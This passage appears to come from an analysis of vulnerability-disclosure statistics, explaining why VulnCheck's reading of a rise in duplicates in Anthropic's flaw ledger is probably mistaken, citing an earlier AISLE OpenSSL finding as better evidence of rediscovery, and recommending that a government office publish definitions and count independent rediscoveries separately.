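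Figures on rediscovery are particularly easy to misread. Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. When VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months, it took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but most of the increase probably comes from Anthropic tidying its records. An earlier VulnCheck review offers better evidence of rediscovery. It found that another company, AISLE, had discovered and repaired a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. A government office should publish its definitions before its first figures, and count independent rediscoveries separately from repeated reports.
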